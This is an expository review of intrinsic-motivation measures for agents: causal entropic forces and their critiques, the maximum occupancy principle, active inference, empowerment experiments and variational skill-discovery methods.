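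Kappen then calculates *s(x)*. The noise follows a bell curve, and the entropy of a bell curve depends on its width but not on where its centre is. With one noisy variable of variance ν,

$$s(x)=\tfrac12\ln\big(2\pi e\,\nu(x)\big)$$

The function *f* no longer appears. Gravity and the pole determine where the next state is likely to be, but its uncertainty depends only on the noise.

If the noise is equally strong in every state, each step adds the same amount of entropy wherever the system is. The total path entropy is then the same for every starting state, so its gradient is zero and there is no force. Ten tosses of a fair coin likewise give 10 bits of entropy, whatever someone does with the results. A hanging pole and an upright pole receive equally varied kicks, so their futures have the same path entropy.

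Wissner-Gross and Freer's own formula leads to the same result. With bell-curve noise, the logarithm of a path's probability depends on the size of its random kicks, not their direction. A first kick to the left therefore gets the same weight as an equal one to the right, and the two cancel unless something else breaks the symmetry.

Noise that varies from state to state would do so, as Kappen's derivation allows. But it would push the system towards places where the noise is stronger, which is not obviously intelligent behaviour. It also cannot explain the demonstrations, because Wissner-Gross and Freer use random kicks of equal strength everywhere.

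Walls are a better candidate. Suppose a particle in a corridor of five cells moves one cell left or right at random, and the horizon is two steps. The particle has four possible paths from the middle cell, which gives a path entropy of 2 bits. If paths that leave the corridor have probability zero, it has only two paths from an end cell, or 1 bit. Path entropy now rises towards the middle, as it should for the particle in the box.

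Kappen rejects walls as an explanation. He reports that collisions in all the examples are elastic, so the particle loses no energy when it bounces, and argues that a path that bounces is the mirror image of one that does not. Whether this preserves path entropy depends on what the path records. At the end of the corridor, a kick into the wall can bounce the particle into the same cell as a kick away from it, so recording position alone would merge the two paths. Wissner-Gross and Freer's paths also record momentum, which generally keeps such paths distinct and supports Kappen. Yet their derivation gives zero probability to paths that run outside the allowed region, as in the corridor example. Kappen accepts that the force need not be zero if walls remove probability in this way, but says that the behaviour would then result entirely from the system's interaction with the walls.

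That might explain the particle in the box, but it is much harder to see how walls would make a cart swing up a pole.

Kappen also considers hidden variables. If the path leaves out part of the system, what remains may no longer be Markov, and then the sum over steps doesn't hold. He thinks this might explain the two puzzles, but not the box or the pole. However, Wissner-Gross and Freer say they measure variety over all parts of the system, and they write the path's probability as a Markov chain. Rounding could also matter, because an upright pole amplifies small kicks. If a path records positions only to a certain precision, kicks that grow produce more distinguishable paths than kicks that fade. But Wissner-Gross and Freer's definition includes no rounding.

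In continuous time, the problem is that path entropy diverges as the time step shrinks to zero, so it has no definite value. The usual remedy is relative entropy, which compares the system's paths with those of a reference system that has the same noise but different predictable motion. Relative entropy can depend on the starting state, and Kappen accepts that its gradient might supply the reported force. But its value also depends on the reference system, which Wissner-Gross and Freer do not specify.

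Kappen's argument shows that the researchers' explanation of their simulations is incomplete, because the entropy they define does not produce the force in the pole example without some further ingredient. The simulations may still have behaved as reported, but until someone identifies that ingredient, they are weak evidence that varied futures by themselves lead to intelligent behaviour.

Canessa (2013) raised a separate complaint about priority. In *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, he compared four of the main equations with ones from his own 2004 work. That work had derived a force from entropy in a simpler model, which used the probabilities of states instead of paths.

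### The dispute over the claims

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised the work in the *New Yorker* in 2013. Ball had found the work interesting and at first protested, but in May he wrote in *Stuck in the middle again* (Ball, 2013) that he might have spoken too hastily.

According to Ball, one of their criticisms was that the physics was made up, since real particles do not behave this way. He still defended the paper on this point, arguing that physicists often ask what would happen if a system obeyed a different rule, which helps them find out which features of a phenomenon are essential. He also thought this rule was well motivated, because some physicists had already proposed that systems far from equilibrium produce entropy as fast as possible, though their proposal involved only the present moment, not the future.

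Davis attributed the disagreement to their disciplines. A physicist may admire a short equation whose results look like elementary intelligence. He told Ball that researchers in psychology and AI want a theory that explains or computes more than its rivals, and "care very little about parsimony". By that standard the four demonstrations add little, because engineers already had ways to balance a pole, and copying the outcome of a crow's tool use does not explain how the crow does it.

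The publicity changed Ball's mind. Wissner-Gross had founded a company around software named Entropica, and its promotional video advertised "a powerful new kind of artificial intelligence that can reproduce complex human behaviors". The video showed the simulated discs beside real animals using tools and cooperating. It also claimed that the software could earn money by trading stocks without being told to. Ball wondered whether it had made any real money or had only done fairly well in a simple simulation of a market. He found the video over the top, but still regarded the paper as "an interesting bit of exploratory physics".

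Wissner-Gross was no more cautious in interviews. Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013) quotes him as saying that "we basically view this as a grand unified theory of intelligence", and that the software "self-determines what its own objective is". The second claim is misleading, because the software's designers chose its objective, which is always to increase causal path entropy. They also chose the horizon and the parts on which the force acts, though they did not have to specify a separate goal for each scene. Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics* extended the theory to world-dominating superintelligence.

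Ball was a little generous in calling the paper itself modest. Wissner-Gross and Freer do hedge, with phrases such as "potentially general". But they also suggest, with only four small simulations as support, that causal entropic forces might be the basis of a universal model of adaptive behaviour, and they list possible applications from the definition of wealth to cosmology.

Their evolutionary suggestion is more plausible. An organism that keeps many futures open might cope better with unexpected change and so survive more often. Natural selection could then favour behaviour that looks like the effect of a causal entropic force. But this is a hypothesis about which strategies succeed, and testing it would require evidence from living things.

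### Entropy and collective motion

Mann and Garnett (2014), in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, applied causal entropy to groups of animals and people, but changed what the entropy represents. They see no clear reason why an individual would desire more varied futures. In their model, entropy describes an observer's uncertainty about where a group's members will eventually end up. They assume as much uncertainty as possible about the distant future and calculate what that implies for the choice the group faces now.

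In their toy example, eight agents choose between two doors. One door leads to four further options and the other to only one, and nobody knows which is which. If the agents knew, spreading them evenly over the five final options would send each one through the better door with probability 4/5. Mann and Garnett average over the two possible arrangements, which gives the probability that *A* of *N* agents choose the first door:

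$$P(A)=\frac12\binom{N}{A}\left[\left(\tfrac45\right)^A\left(\tfrac15\right)^{N-A}+\left(\tfrac15\right)^A\left(\tfrac45\right)^{N-A}\right]$$

All eight agents choose the same door about 17% of the time. If each chose by tossing a fair coin, they would do so less than 1% of the time. The agents tend to choose the same door because the better door is the same for all of them.

In the general model, each option leads to an unknown number of others, which branch in turn. If no branch ever dies out, the share of all futures that lies behind the first door is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose *A* agents have already chosen the first door and *B* the second. The next one then chooses the first with probability

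$$\frac{A+1}{A+B+2}$$

With three agents at one door and one at the other, the newcomer joins the three with probability 2/3. If branches are likely to die out, newcomers favour the larger group more strongly, and almost everyone follows whoever chooses first. This can help the group avoid danger. If each agent has a 10% chance of noticing a threat and otherwise picks a door at random, a lone agent avoids the threat 55% of the time. A group of ten that always follows any member who notices the threat avoids it 83% of the time, and Mann and Garnett's model comes close to this when branches are very likely to die out.

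The rule in the formula is a form of Weber's law, in which the response depends on proportions instead of absolute numbers. Mann and Garnett cite experiments on insects, fish and people that support it. In other experiments, individuals responded more sharply to a majority, which Mann and Garnett suggest could come from many small responses adding up. Even if the formula fit the data perfectly, that would not show that entropy is responsible, because the formula is identical to Laplace's rule of succession, a much older result about estimating an unknown proportion from a few observations when every value is equally likely beforehand. Animals that treated one another's choices as evidence about which door was better could follow the same rule.

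Groups can also form patterns without foresight. Andrecut (2025), in *Entropically Driven Agents*, simulated agents that wander at random on a square grid and stop while they are touching at least two others. These agents gather into long, branching chains without maximising anything. A connected cluster stretches across the grid once agents occupy about 46% of the cells, compared with about 59% when they are placed at random and never move. Andrecut contrasts his agents with those in a 2019 study by Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza, which maximise their causal path entropy and organise themselves into spatial patterns.

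Andrecut attributes the clustering to an attractive entropic force. His main evidence is that the variety of neighbourhoods around empty cells also peaks at a density of 46%, but this does not show that entropy pulls the agents together. The stopping rule is a simpler explanation, because an agent that wanders into contact with two others stays there and can then help to trap the next. Biologists therefore cannot infer from clustering alone that animals are keeping their options open.

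## Is having many possible futures the same as controlling them?

Having many possible futures is not the same as controlling them, because some of the variety may come from chance. Over a single step, the entropy of the outcome splits into exactly these two parts:

$$H(S') = I(A;S') + H(S'\mid A)$$

Here *A* is the action and *S′* is the next state. This rearranges the definition of mutual information. The mutual information is the variety in the next state that the agent's choice accounts for, and *H*(*S′* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known.

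If an agent presses buttons uniformly at random, the outcome has 2 bits of entropy in both the hub and the roulette room, so entropy alone doesn't distinguish the two rooms. Splitting the entropy by source does, because both bits come from choice in the hub and from chance in the roulette room. In each of the four rooms, the part that comes from choice under these random presses equals the room's empowerment.

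Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, call the remaining uncertainty "unactionable sensory information", which is what an agent can sense but not affect. Mutual information also leaves out differences between actions when the agent cannot detect those differences in the result, such as which dead button it pressed in the closed cell.

Variety and control are the same in a deterministic world where the agent knows its starting state, because nothing is left to chance. They differ when the world is noisy or contains other agents whose behaviour the first agent cannot predict.

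### The maximum occupancy principle

The maximum occupancy principle counts variety as valuable even when it comes from chance. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents try to "occupy" as many future paths of actions and states as they can. Along any one path, the agent's return is larger when its actions and their results were less probable:

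$$R=-\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\log_2\!\left[\pi(a_t\mid s_t)^{\alpha}\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)^{\beta}\right]$$

Here π is the policy, γ is the discount factor, and α and β are the weights on actions and states. The action weight must be positive, while the state weight can be zero. (The researchers use natural logarithms, and base 2 gives the same quantity in bits.) Averaging over everything that might happen gives the value of a state under that policy:

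$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(\alpha H(A\mid s_t)+\beta H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\Big)\right]$$

*H*(*A* | *s*ₜ) measures how random the agent's choice is, and *H*(*S′* | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) measures how uncertain the next state is once the agent has chosen. Mutual information subtracts this second term, while the maximum occupancy principle adds it when the state weight is positive.

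| Starting room | Entropy of the outcome, in bits | Occupancy with both weights at 1 | Occupancy with state weight 0 | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hub | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Slippery hub | 2 | 3.36 | 2 | 0.64 |
| Roulette room | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

With both weights at 1, the roulette room scores highest, although the agent has no control there. With a state weight of 0, the roulette room ties with the hub. These one-step scores are also the rooms' full values, because the agent can only stay put once it reaches an end room, which adds nothing to the score.

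The closed cell scores 0 only if "stay" counts as its one action. If the four dead buttons count as four actions, an agent can choose among them at random forever and collect 2 bits at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, that adds up to 20 bits, five times the score of the roulette room. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues avoid this problem in their grid worlds by removing moves into walls. When they gave every living state the same nine actions, the agent's behaviour changed.

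They also mention that a state weight of −1 approximates empowerment. The approximation is exact in the hub, the slippery hub and the roulette room. It fails in the cell with four working but useless actions, where it gives 2 bits per step, because the formula measures the variety of actions, not outcomes.

### Why the agent avoids dying

The highest value that any policy can achieve from a state satisfies a recursion:

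$$V^*(s)=\alpha\log_2\sum_a 2^{\left[\beta H(S'\mid s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)V^*(s')\right]/\alpha}$$

The expression in square brackets is an action's value, excluding the randomness of choosing it. It adds the uncertainty the action creates immediately to the discounted value of wherever the action leads. The best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to the corresponding power of 2. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the recursion has only one solution and that a computer can find it by starting from any guess and applying the recursion repeatedly.

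In this model, death is an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where its only action is to do nothing. Both entropies stay at zero there, so the agent has a reason to stay alive without a separate reward for survival.

An occupancy-seeking agent avoids dead ends only to a degree. In the hub with the extra "wait" button, an agent that moves to the most empowered next state never leaves. For an occupancy-seeking agent with an action weight of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the recursion gives the hub a value of 4.04 bits, and the agent waits only 76% of the time, so it enters one of the dead-end rooms after about four presses on average. With a discount factor of 0.99, it waits 96% of the time and lasts about 23 presses. Leaving reduces the variety of its future, but so would never trying the other buttons, so the agent gives every available action some probability.

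Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues support their choice of entropy with a uniqueness theorem. They require that less probable paths count for more, that the measure changes smoothly with probability, and that the occupancy of a two-step path is the sum of the occupancies of its steps. Only entropy meets all three conditions. This is a good argument for how to measure occupancy, but it gives no reason to think that animals or anything else seek it. The theorem also gives actions and states equal weight, whereas most of the simulations use an action weight of 1 and a state weight of 0. (In a deterministic world the state weight makes no difference.)

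### What occupancy-seeking agents did

The simplest simulation was a grid of four connected rooms with food in a corner of each. The agent used one unit of energy per step and died if it ran out. It visited all four rooms, and every location in them unless the food provided little energy. A reward-seeking agent stayed near one food source most of the time, even though the researchers made 45% of its choices random so that it would survive about as long as the first agent. An agent that moved entirely at random soon starved.

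When energy was low, the occupancy-seeking agent headed for food with almost no variation in its route. This is more informative than its wandering, which is expected of an agent built to maximise variety. The principle produced purposeful behaviour without a reward for eating when future variety depended on it. In an open space with no deaths and equal options everywhere, the best policy is a random walk. Kappen's objection to causal path entropy does not apply to the grid, because some states offer fewer actions than others and dead states offer only one.

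Another grid contained a "mouse", controlled by the principle, and a "cat" that chased it. The mouse often lured the cat round an obstacle and then ran to the food. It went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, whereas an agent rewarded only for staying alive went clockwise up to 90% of the time. Having several escape routes would help against a predator that learned the usual one. The simulated cat did not learn, so the experiment shows that the principle produces varied escapes but not that the variety was useful.

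On the cart with a hinged pole, the agent died if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the end of its track. It swung the pole from side to side within those limits, which the researchers describe as dancing. The reward-seeking agent kept the pole almost upright. The researchers also trained a simulated four-legged robot using a standard learning algorithm with every external reward set to zero, and it learned to stand, walk, jump and spin.

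In most of these cases the state weight was 0. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues needed a positive weight for an example they describe as a basic form of altruism. An agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. With a state weight of 0, the fence was open about half the time. With a weight of 1 it was open nearly all the time, because a free pet makes the next state less predictable. "Altruism" seems too generous a word, because the calculation includes nothing about what is good for the pet. The agent would also open the fence for a ball that moved just as randomly.

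### How empowerment-driven agents compared

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues ran agents driven by empowerment in the same four-room grid and on the same cart. In the grid, the agent calculated its empowerment over five steps and moved back and forth between the food source and the middle of a room, from which it could reach many places. On the cart, an agent that calculated empowerment over three steps kept the pole nearly upright. The researchers conclude that empowerment leads to a narrow range of behaviour, while maximum occupancy leads to a wide one.

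Part of the difference comes from the rule for choosing actions. The empowerment-driven agents always moved to the accessible state with the highest score and chose randomly only to break ties, so their behaviour was bound to be repetitive. The occupancy-seeking agent also had a longer horizon in the grid, where its discount factor of 0.99 gave weight to events about a hundred steps away, compared with five steps for empowerment. And the researchers judged the agents largely by how varied their behaviour was, which only the occupancy-seeking agent was trying to maximise. An empowerment-driven agent maximises its own measure by staying where it has the most control.

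### Hidden food and active inference

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extends the principle to worlds the agent can only partly observe. The agent lives on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Food appears and disappears at random, and the agent can check a source only by standing on it. It therefore keeps a belief, the probability that each source currently has food, and updates it after every step. The recursion is the same as before, except that each state now includes the agent's belief.

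They compare this agent with one based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which agents act to bring about the observations their own model of the world predicts. In this version, the agent prefers all living states equally and starvation much less. It tries to keep both risk and ambiguity low, now and in the future. Risk is the gap between the states it predicts and the ones it prefers, and ambiguity is how uncertain its observations would leave it about the hidden food. A separate setting, the inverse temperature, determines how strictly it favors actions that keep risk and ambiguity low.

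With the inverse temperature set to 0.8, the two agents lived for a similar time and chose their actions about equally randomly. But the occupancy-seeking agent travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, while the active inference agent did so 3.8 times. The occupancy-seeking agent stood on a food source 26% of the time, and the active inference agent 41%. An agent can therefore act randomly without going far, because its moves can cancel out.

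Mylonas and Moreno-Bote conclude that maximum occupancy achieves both exploration and survival, while active inference trades one for the other. But their comparison used an active inference setting near the short-lived end of the range. The active inference agent survived for an average of 539 steps at an inverse temperature of 0.5 and 4,883 steps at 10, where it almost never left one food source. An agent that needed above all to stay alive would do better with active inference at 10 than with maximum occupancy.

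The design of the world also matters. The active inference agent could learn about the hidden state only at the food sources, so reducing risk and reducing ambiguity both led it to the same two corners. The researchers expect it to explore more widely in worlds with more to learn. They also had to choose a penalty for dying. With no penalty, some versions of the agent preferred to starve. The agent's stated preferences implied a penalty of about 1,382, but the researchers used 100 because the higher value made the agent live longer and cover much less ground.

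Another agent, tested with empowerment over five steps, stayed near one food source. The sources are in corners eight moves apart, so from one corner the agent could not take the other into account. A ten-step horizon would have covered the distance but required far more computation.

### Are these all the same drive?

Kiefer argues that empowerment, active inference and maximum occupancy are all forms of constrained entropy maximisation, in which an agent keeps something as varied as possible while meeting a condition. In empowerment, the observations should be varied, but the agent's actions must control them. In active inference, the states should be varied, but the observations must fit the agent's model. Maximum occupancy appears to have no condition.

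Kiefer thinks the simulated agents have a hidden goal of survival, built into the description of their world. They avoid death only because their designers gave dead agents one action and no further uncertainty. In reality, a dead body breaks down and mixes with its surroundings, which can then be arranged in many more ways than before, so entropy rises. An agent that simply maximised the entropy of the world should therefore find death attractive.

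The objection is strongest when the state weight is positive and the states include details of the body. With a state weight of 0, only the variety of the agent's actions counts, and a corpse doesn't act. But this still requires first separating what the agent does from what merely happens to its body, and Kiefer says this condition is hidden. A designer who wanted a robot to protect itself would have to tell it which states count as losing the ability to act.

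Kiefer also complained that the earlier experiments mostly set the state weight to 0 and let the agent observe everything, which left active inference with no ambiguity to reduce. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote addressed the case where some information is hidden from the agent, but they also used a state weight of 0 throughout.

The shared description helps relate the three proposals mathematically, but they are not interchangeable. Empowerment subtracts the uncertainty left after the agent acts, while maximum occupancy with a positive state weight adds it. Empowerment therefore gives the roulette room 0 bits, and maximum occupancy gives it 4.

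### When seeking variety rewards noise

A positive state weight makes noise attractive in itself. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example in which an agent chooses once between reading a bit it does not know and triggering a random event with two equally likely results. Neither choice leads to anything further. With both weights at 1, the best policy is to read the bit with probability 1/3 and trigger the random event with probability 2/3. Although the agent does not know the bit, its value is fixed, so reading it adds no transition entropy.

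Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found the same attraction in their simulations. In one version of the cart experiment, the agent's pushes sometimes failed on the right half of the track. With a state weight of 1, the agent spent more of its time there, and under some settings this shortened its life considerably. The attraction was greatest at an intermediate failure rate, which makes sense because a push that always fails is as predictable as one that always works. With a weight of 0, the agent avoided that side, and avoided it more as failures became more common.

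Foresight can counteract an agent's attraction to randomness. In a version of the four-room grid, one room moved the agent at random whatever it did. Agents with a positive state weight spent less time in that room when their discount factor was higher, because they could not reliably reach food from it. But foresight helps only if the noise threatens the agent's future. If two actions differ only in that one adds 1 bit of randomness, an agent with both weights at 1 is twice as likely to choose the more random one, however far ahead it looks. Consistent with this, the four-legged robot spent more time in the noisy half of its arena as its state weight rose, with little effect on how long it survived.

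Seeking variety is therefore reasonable when the variety comes mostly from the agent's own choices, or when being unpredictable is useful in itself, as it is for prey. Setting the state weight to 0 removes the direct reward for noise, but the result still isn't a measure of control, because an agent choosing between the hub and the roulette room would have no reason to prefer the hub.

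## What do agents do when one of these measures is their only motive?

An agent that maximises only its empowerment usually looks for a position from which it could do a great deal and stays there. (Agents that maximise occupancy keep moving.) Researchers have observed this in mazes, on simulated pendulums and in worlds made of blocks. They have also replaced the exact calculations with learned estimates, which work in larger worlds but introduce errors. How much the behaviour matters depends on which hypothesis it is meant to support, and Salge and colleagues distinguish three.

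### Three hypotheses about empowerment

The behavioural hypothesis is that organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising their empowerment. Simulated agents that act like animals in similar situations would support it a little. Better evidence would be correct predictions of an animal's behaviour, calculated from how each option would change its empowerment. If people judge situations in a similar way, they should also prefer situations that give them high empowerment. A stronger version is that organisms actually calculate empowerment, but Salge and colleagues do not defend it for living things.

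The evolutionary hypothesis is that natural selection tends to increase an organism's empowerment. An organism wastes energy on muscles whose effects it can't detect and on sensors for things unrelated to what it does. Fish that live in permanent darkness, for example, have little use for good eyes. Researchers could test the hypothesis by evolving simulated organisms for some other purpose and checking whether their empowerment rises. They could also design a body for high empowerment and see whether it looks sensible.

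Klyubin and colleagues tried the second test on an infinite grid containing a marker substance that thins out with distance from the centre. A genetic algorithm, which improves designs by repeated mutation and selection, arranged the agent's sensors to give the highest four-step empowerment, with a small penalty for each sensor. The evolved sensors gave the agent's rough position in two dimensions when it started near the centre, but only the direction of the centre when it started far away. Both layouts are sensible, but the algorithm selected for empowerment directly, so the experiment cannot show that selection for survival would have the same effect.

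According to the AI hypothesis, maximising empowerment produces behaviour that helps with a range of goals. The natural test is to let an agent maximise empowerment before giving it a task, then see whether doing so helped. Goals that require giving up control, such as reaching one of the end rooms, are a known exception. Salge and colleagues consider all three hypotheses unproven and warn that they may be too general to test except in specific cases.

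### Mazes and taxis

The oldest example is a ten-by-ten maze in which the agent can move in four directions or stay put. With a horizon of five steps, its empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, meaning it can reach 11 cells from the worst position and 46 from the best. An agent that always moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest empowerment stops at a local peak, even if a better cell lies just beyond a few worse ones.

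Anthony and colleagues, whose work Salge and colleagues summarise, found that high empowerment also correlates strongly with short average distances outside mazes, both in a grid with a movable box and in random networks where a few states have very many connections. But the correlation broke down when the agent was too far from the box to affect it within its horizon. Empowerment is then the same in every direction, so it cannot guide the agent to the box.

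Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, calculated three-step empowerment in a standard problem where a taxi must pick up and deliver a passenger on a five-by-five grid. 20% of the taxi's moves go in a random direction. Its empowerment ranges from about 2.2 to 4.0 bits. Empowerment is generally higher in the middle of the grid than in the corners, but it also rises around the waiting passenger and, once the passenger is in the car, around the destination. The taxi needs to visit both places to make a delivery, although the calculation includes no reward for doing so.

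The match is partly built into the problem. Picking up and dropping off do something only in the right cell, so a taxi there has an extra way to change the world. A successful delivery also restarts the problem and puts the taxi back in the centre, which adds more outcomes. The designers attached these special effects to the events they wanted the taxi to bring about. High empowerment will mark useful subgoals wherever special effects and desired events coincide, but empowerment would rise just as readily around a switch that did something pointless.

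### Swinging up a pendulum

A pendulum with a weak motor is a harder test, because the motor cannot lift it directly. The agent has to swing it back and forth to build up energy, then slow it down in time to balance it upright. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung and colleagues' agent does not know the pendulum's dynamics at the start and learns a model from its own movements. Salge and colleagues report that this agent swings the pendulum up and keeps it there, even when it needs several swings. The method also worked on a simulated bicycle and on a double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint.

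Salge and colleagues' own simple controller predicts the state that each of five possible accelerations would lead to, then picks the acceleration that leads to the highest empowerment. The pendulum usually ends up balanced at the top, though its empowerment sometimes falls on the way. A moving pendulum can't keep both its position and its speed, so the controller must sometimes choose among states that all have lower empowerment than the present one. This helps, because the pendulum can't get stuck on a local peak as the agent in the maze does. Nobody knew in general when such short-sighted choices would lead to the best state overall.

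Later versions produced the same behaviour. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023), the agent could apply a torque of at most 1 newton metre to the pendulum. It used full torque at first and reached the top after about 10 to 13 seconds, depending on which of three definitions of empowerment it used, then needed only very small torques to stay there. Karl and colleagues also found that their faster approximation of empowerment peaked when the pendulum was upright and still.

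The upright position has the highest empowerment because it is unstable. A slight push at the top grows into a large difference in where the pendulum ends up, while gravity counteracts the same push at the bottom. In the linear approximation, the gain on the agent's actions is therefore larger at the top. Kappen's objection to causal path entropy doesn't apply to empowerment, because empowerment compares the noise with the effect of the agent's push, and that effect depends on where the pendulum is.

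The result also depends on the motor and the time step. With other settings, Salge and colleagues' pendulum swung back and forth indefinitely or, with a strong motor, stayed at the bottom. Pole balancing is also a favourable test. Jung and colleagues say that empowerment suits problems where the aim is to keep a system "alive" and failure means losing control. An agent that seeks control should do well at such problems, so its success there is little evidence that it would do well at others.

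### Worlds that the agent rebuilds

In 2014 Salge and colleagues let an agent change its surroundings. Their three-dimensional world, inspired by Minecraft, consists of blocks that the agent can pick up, put down or destroy. The agent has a perfect model of how the world works. The standard version has 12 actions and a horizon of 15 steps, which gives about 15 quadrillion possible action sequences. It therefore estimates the empowerment of each possible next state from 1,000 random sequences and picks the state with the highest estimate.

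The researchers first tested the same rule with three different bodies in a world three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth in the lowest five layers. After 1,000 turns, an agent that could climb one block at a time had usually dug down and used the earth to build something like a staircase. A flying agent had cleared the blocks out of its way. An agent that could not climb mostly stayed where it was, because it could never get back out of a hole. An observer could often tell from the finished world how the agent could move.

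Empowerment counts every place the agent could reach, including those from which it could not return. The agent that couldn't climb therefore scored high partly because it could dig down to the positions below, although it would lose most of its options by doing so. Another measure, "sustainable empowerment", counts only places from which the agent can get back.

A second world contained a stream of lava that killed any agent next to it. The climbing agent usually took a block of earth, placed it over the stream and crossed to the larger side. Its horizon was 15 steps, but it chose one action at a time and never committed to a sequence for building a bridge. Each action, such as picking up the block, led to a state from which it could reach more positions.

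In the third world, lava spread every five turns from the opposite corner. None of the agents died in about 50 trials. Most built a small island on top of the lava, some covered themselves and dug tunnels, and others stopped the flow with dams and trenches. They all began in the same situation with the same motive, and the differences came from the random choice of sequences to test. An agent that happened to place a few blocks early was in a better position to build a dam later.

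These experiments support a modest version of the AI hypothesis, since one rule produced sensible behaviour for several bodies and dangers. But the researchers made two choices that favoured the result. They counted only where the agent could go, which encouraged it to build paths and remove obstacles. They also defined death as being unable to move, so death automatically had the lowest score. An agent with a less accurate model of its world might have learned what lava does only by touching it.

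### Why maximising empowerment is not the same as exploring

Agents in these worlds often travel far, but only because they expect more control elsewhere. Once an agent reaches the best state it knows of, it has a reason to stay. Salge and colleagues therefore describe empowerment as a complement to curiosity rather than a competitor.

In *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Mohamed and Rezende (2015) describe the action distribution that achieves the channel capacity as an efficient exploration policy, but they note that the agent uses it only for internal planning and follows a different policy when it acts.

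Jung and colleagues used empowerment to guide exploration while the agent was still learning how its world worked. The agent looked for highly empowered states first, so it could find the goal without trying everything. This is efficient when the goal is a state that gives the agent a lot of control, but the agent may neglect states it does not yet understand.

### Replacing the calculation with a guess

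Exact methods need either a list of every outcome or the probability of each one. An agent that sees the world through a camera has neither. Mohamed and Rezende's solution begins with the other way of writing mutual information:

$$I(A;S'\mid s)=H(A\mid s)-H(A\mid S',s)$$

Here *A* is a sequence of actions and *S′* is the state it leads to. The first term measures how varied the agent's choices are. The second measures how uncertain someone would still be about the choice after seeing the resulting state. If each choice leads to a recognisably different state, the second term is small.

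To calculate the second term exactly, the agent would need the true probability of every action given the result, *p(a|s′,s)*. Mohamed and Rezende instead train a neural network, the decoder, to guess the action from the states before and after it. The decoder's probabilities are *q(a|s′,s)*. On average, nobody can give the true answer a higher log probability than someone who uses the true probabilities, so

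$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(A\mid S',s)\right]\le \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 p(A\mid S',s)\right]=-H(A\mid S',s)$$

Substituting this into the first equation gives

$$I(A;S'\mid s)\ge H(A\mid s)+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(A\mid S',s)\right]$$

The right-hand side is a variational lower bound that Barber and Agakov had derived earlier. It never exceeds the true mutual information, and the two are equal when the decoder's probabilities are exactly right. The agent can estimate this bound without knowing the world's probabilities, by acting, seeing what happens and checking how well the decoder guesses.

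In the slippery hub, suppose the agent presses the four buttons equally often, so the first term is 2 bits. An untrained decoder that gives every button a probability of 1/4 makes the second term −2 bits, so the bound is 0. A perfect decoder gives 0.7 to the button that matches the end room and 0.1 to each of the others, which raises the bound to 0.643 bits, the room's true empowerment. An overconfident decoder that gives 0.97 to the matching button and 0.01 to each of the others pushes the bound slightly below zero, because when the agent slips, the decoder is heavily penalized for giving the button the agent pressed a probability of only 0.01.

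Mohamed and Rezende's algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Choose action sequences from a distribution called the source, carry them out and record where they lead.
2. Train the decoder to give a higher probability to the sequences that the agent actually used.
3. Shift the source towards sequences that the decoder can recognise.
4. Train another network to predict the resulting score directly from the starting state.

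Ordinary reinforcement learning can then use the predicted score as a reward. Mohamed and Rezende report that their agents behaved like agents using the exact calculation where they could compare the two, and that the method also worked directly from images. *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017) extended this approach to continuous states and actions, and the learned policy reliably swung up a pendulum.

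### From actions to skills

The same bound led to a branch of research called skill discovery. *Variational Intrinsic Control* replaces the fixed sequence of actions with a skill, a policy that can react to what the agent sees. The agent draws a label *z*, follows the skill with that label, and the decoder guesses the label from where the agent ends up. The agent's reward is

$$r=\log_2 q(z\mid s_0,s_{\text{end}})-\log_2 p(z\mid s_0)$$

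where *p(z|s₀)* is the probability of choosing that skill in the starting state *s*₀. The reward is high when the decoder recognises a skill that it could not have guessed in advance. Different skills therefore learn to lead to different places.

*Diversity Is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) simplified the method. The decoder guesses the skill from every state along the way, not just the last, and the agent always picks its skills with equal probability. With 16 skills, the reward is 0 bits when the decoder gives the correct skill a probability of 1/16, and 4 bits when it gives it a probability of 1. Simulated robots learned to walk and jump without any reward for doing so. The method trains an agent to do many recognisably different things, but it no longer measures empowerment, because it doesn't search for the best distribution over skills.

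These papers are now mainly of historical interest, but the idea is still in use. A recurring complaint is that mutual information ignores distance. Once the decoder can identify all 16 skills, the reward is 4 bits whether the robots cross the room or hold their legs at slightly different angles. A later method, METRA, instead rewards skills for taking the agent to states that are many steps apart. Its developers presented this as a move away from mutual information, but *Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2025) argued that mutual information could largely explain METRA's success and introduced a simpler method that performed about as well.

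Empowerment researchers have not settled on learned estimates either. Shah and colleagues chose the linear-Gaussian approximation for their 2026 simulations partly because it needs no trained network.

### What goes wrong when an agent maximises a lower bound

A lower bound can rise either because the agent gains more influence or because the decoder gets better at recognising the influence the agent already has. An agent that sees only the bound cannot tell which has happened.

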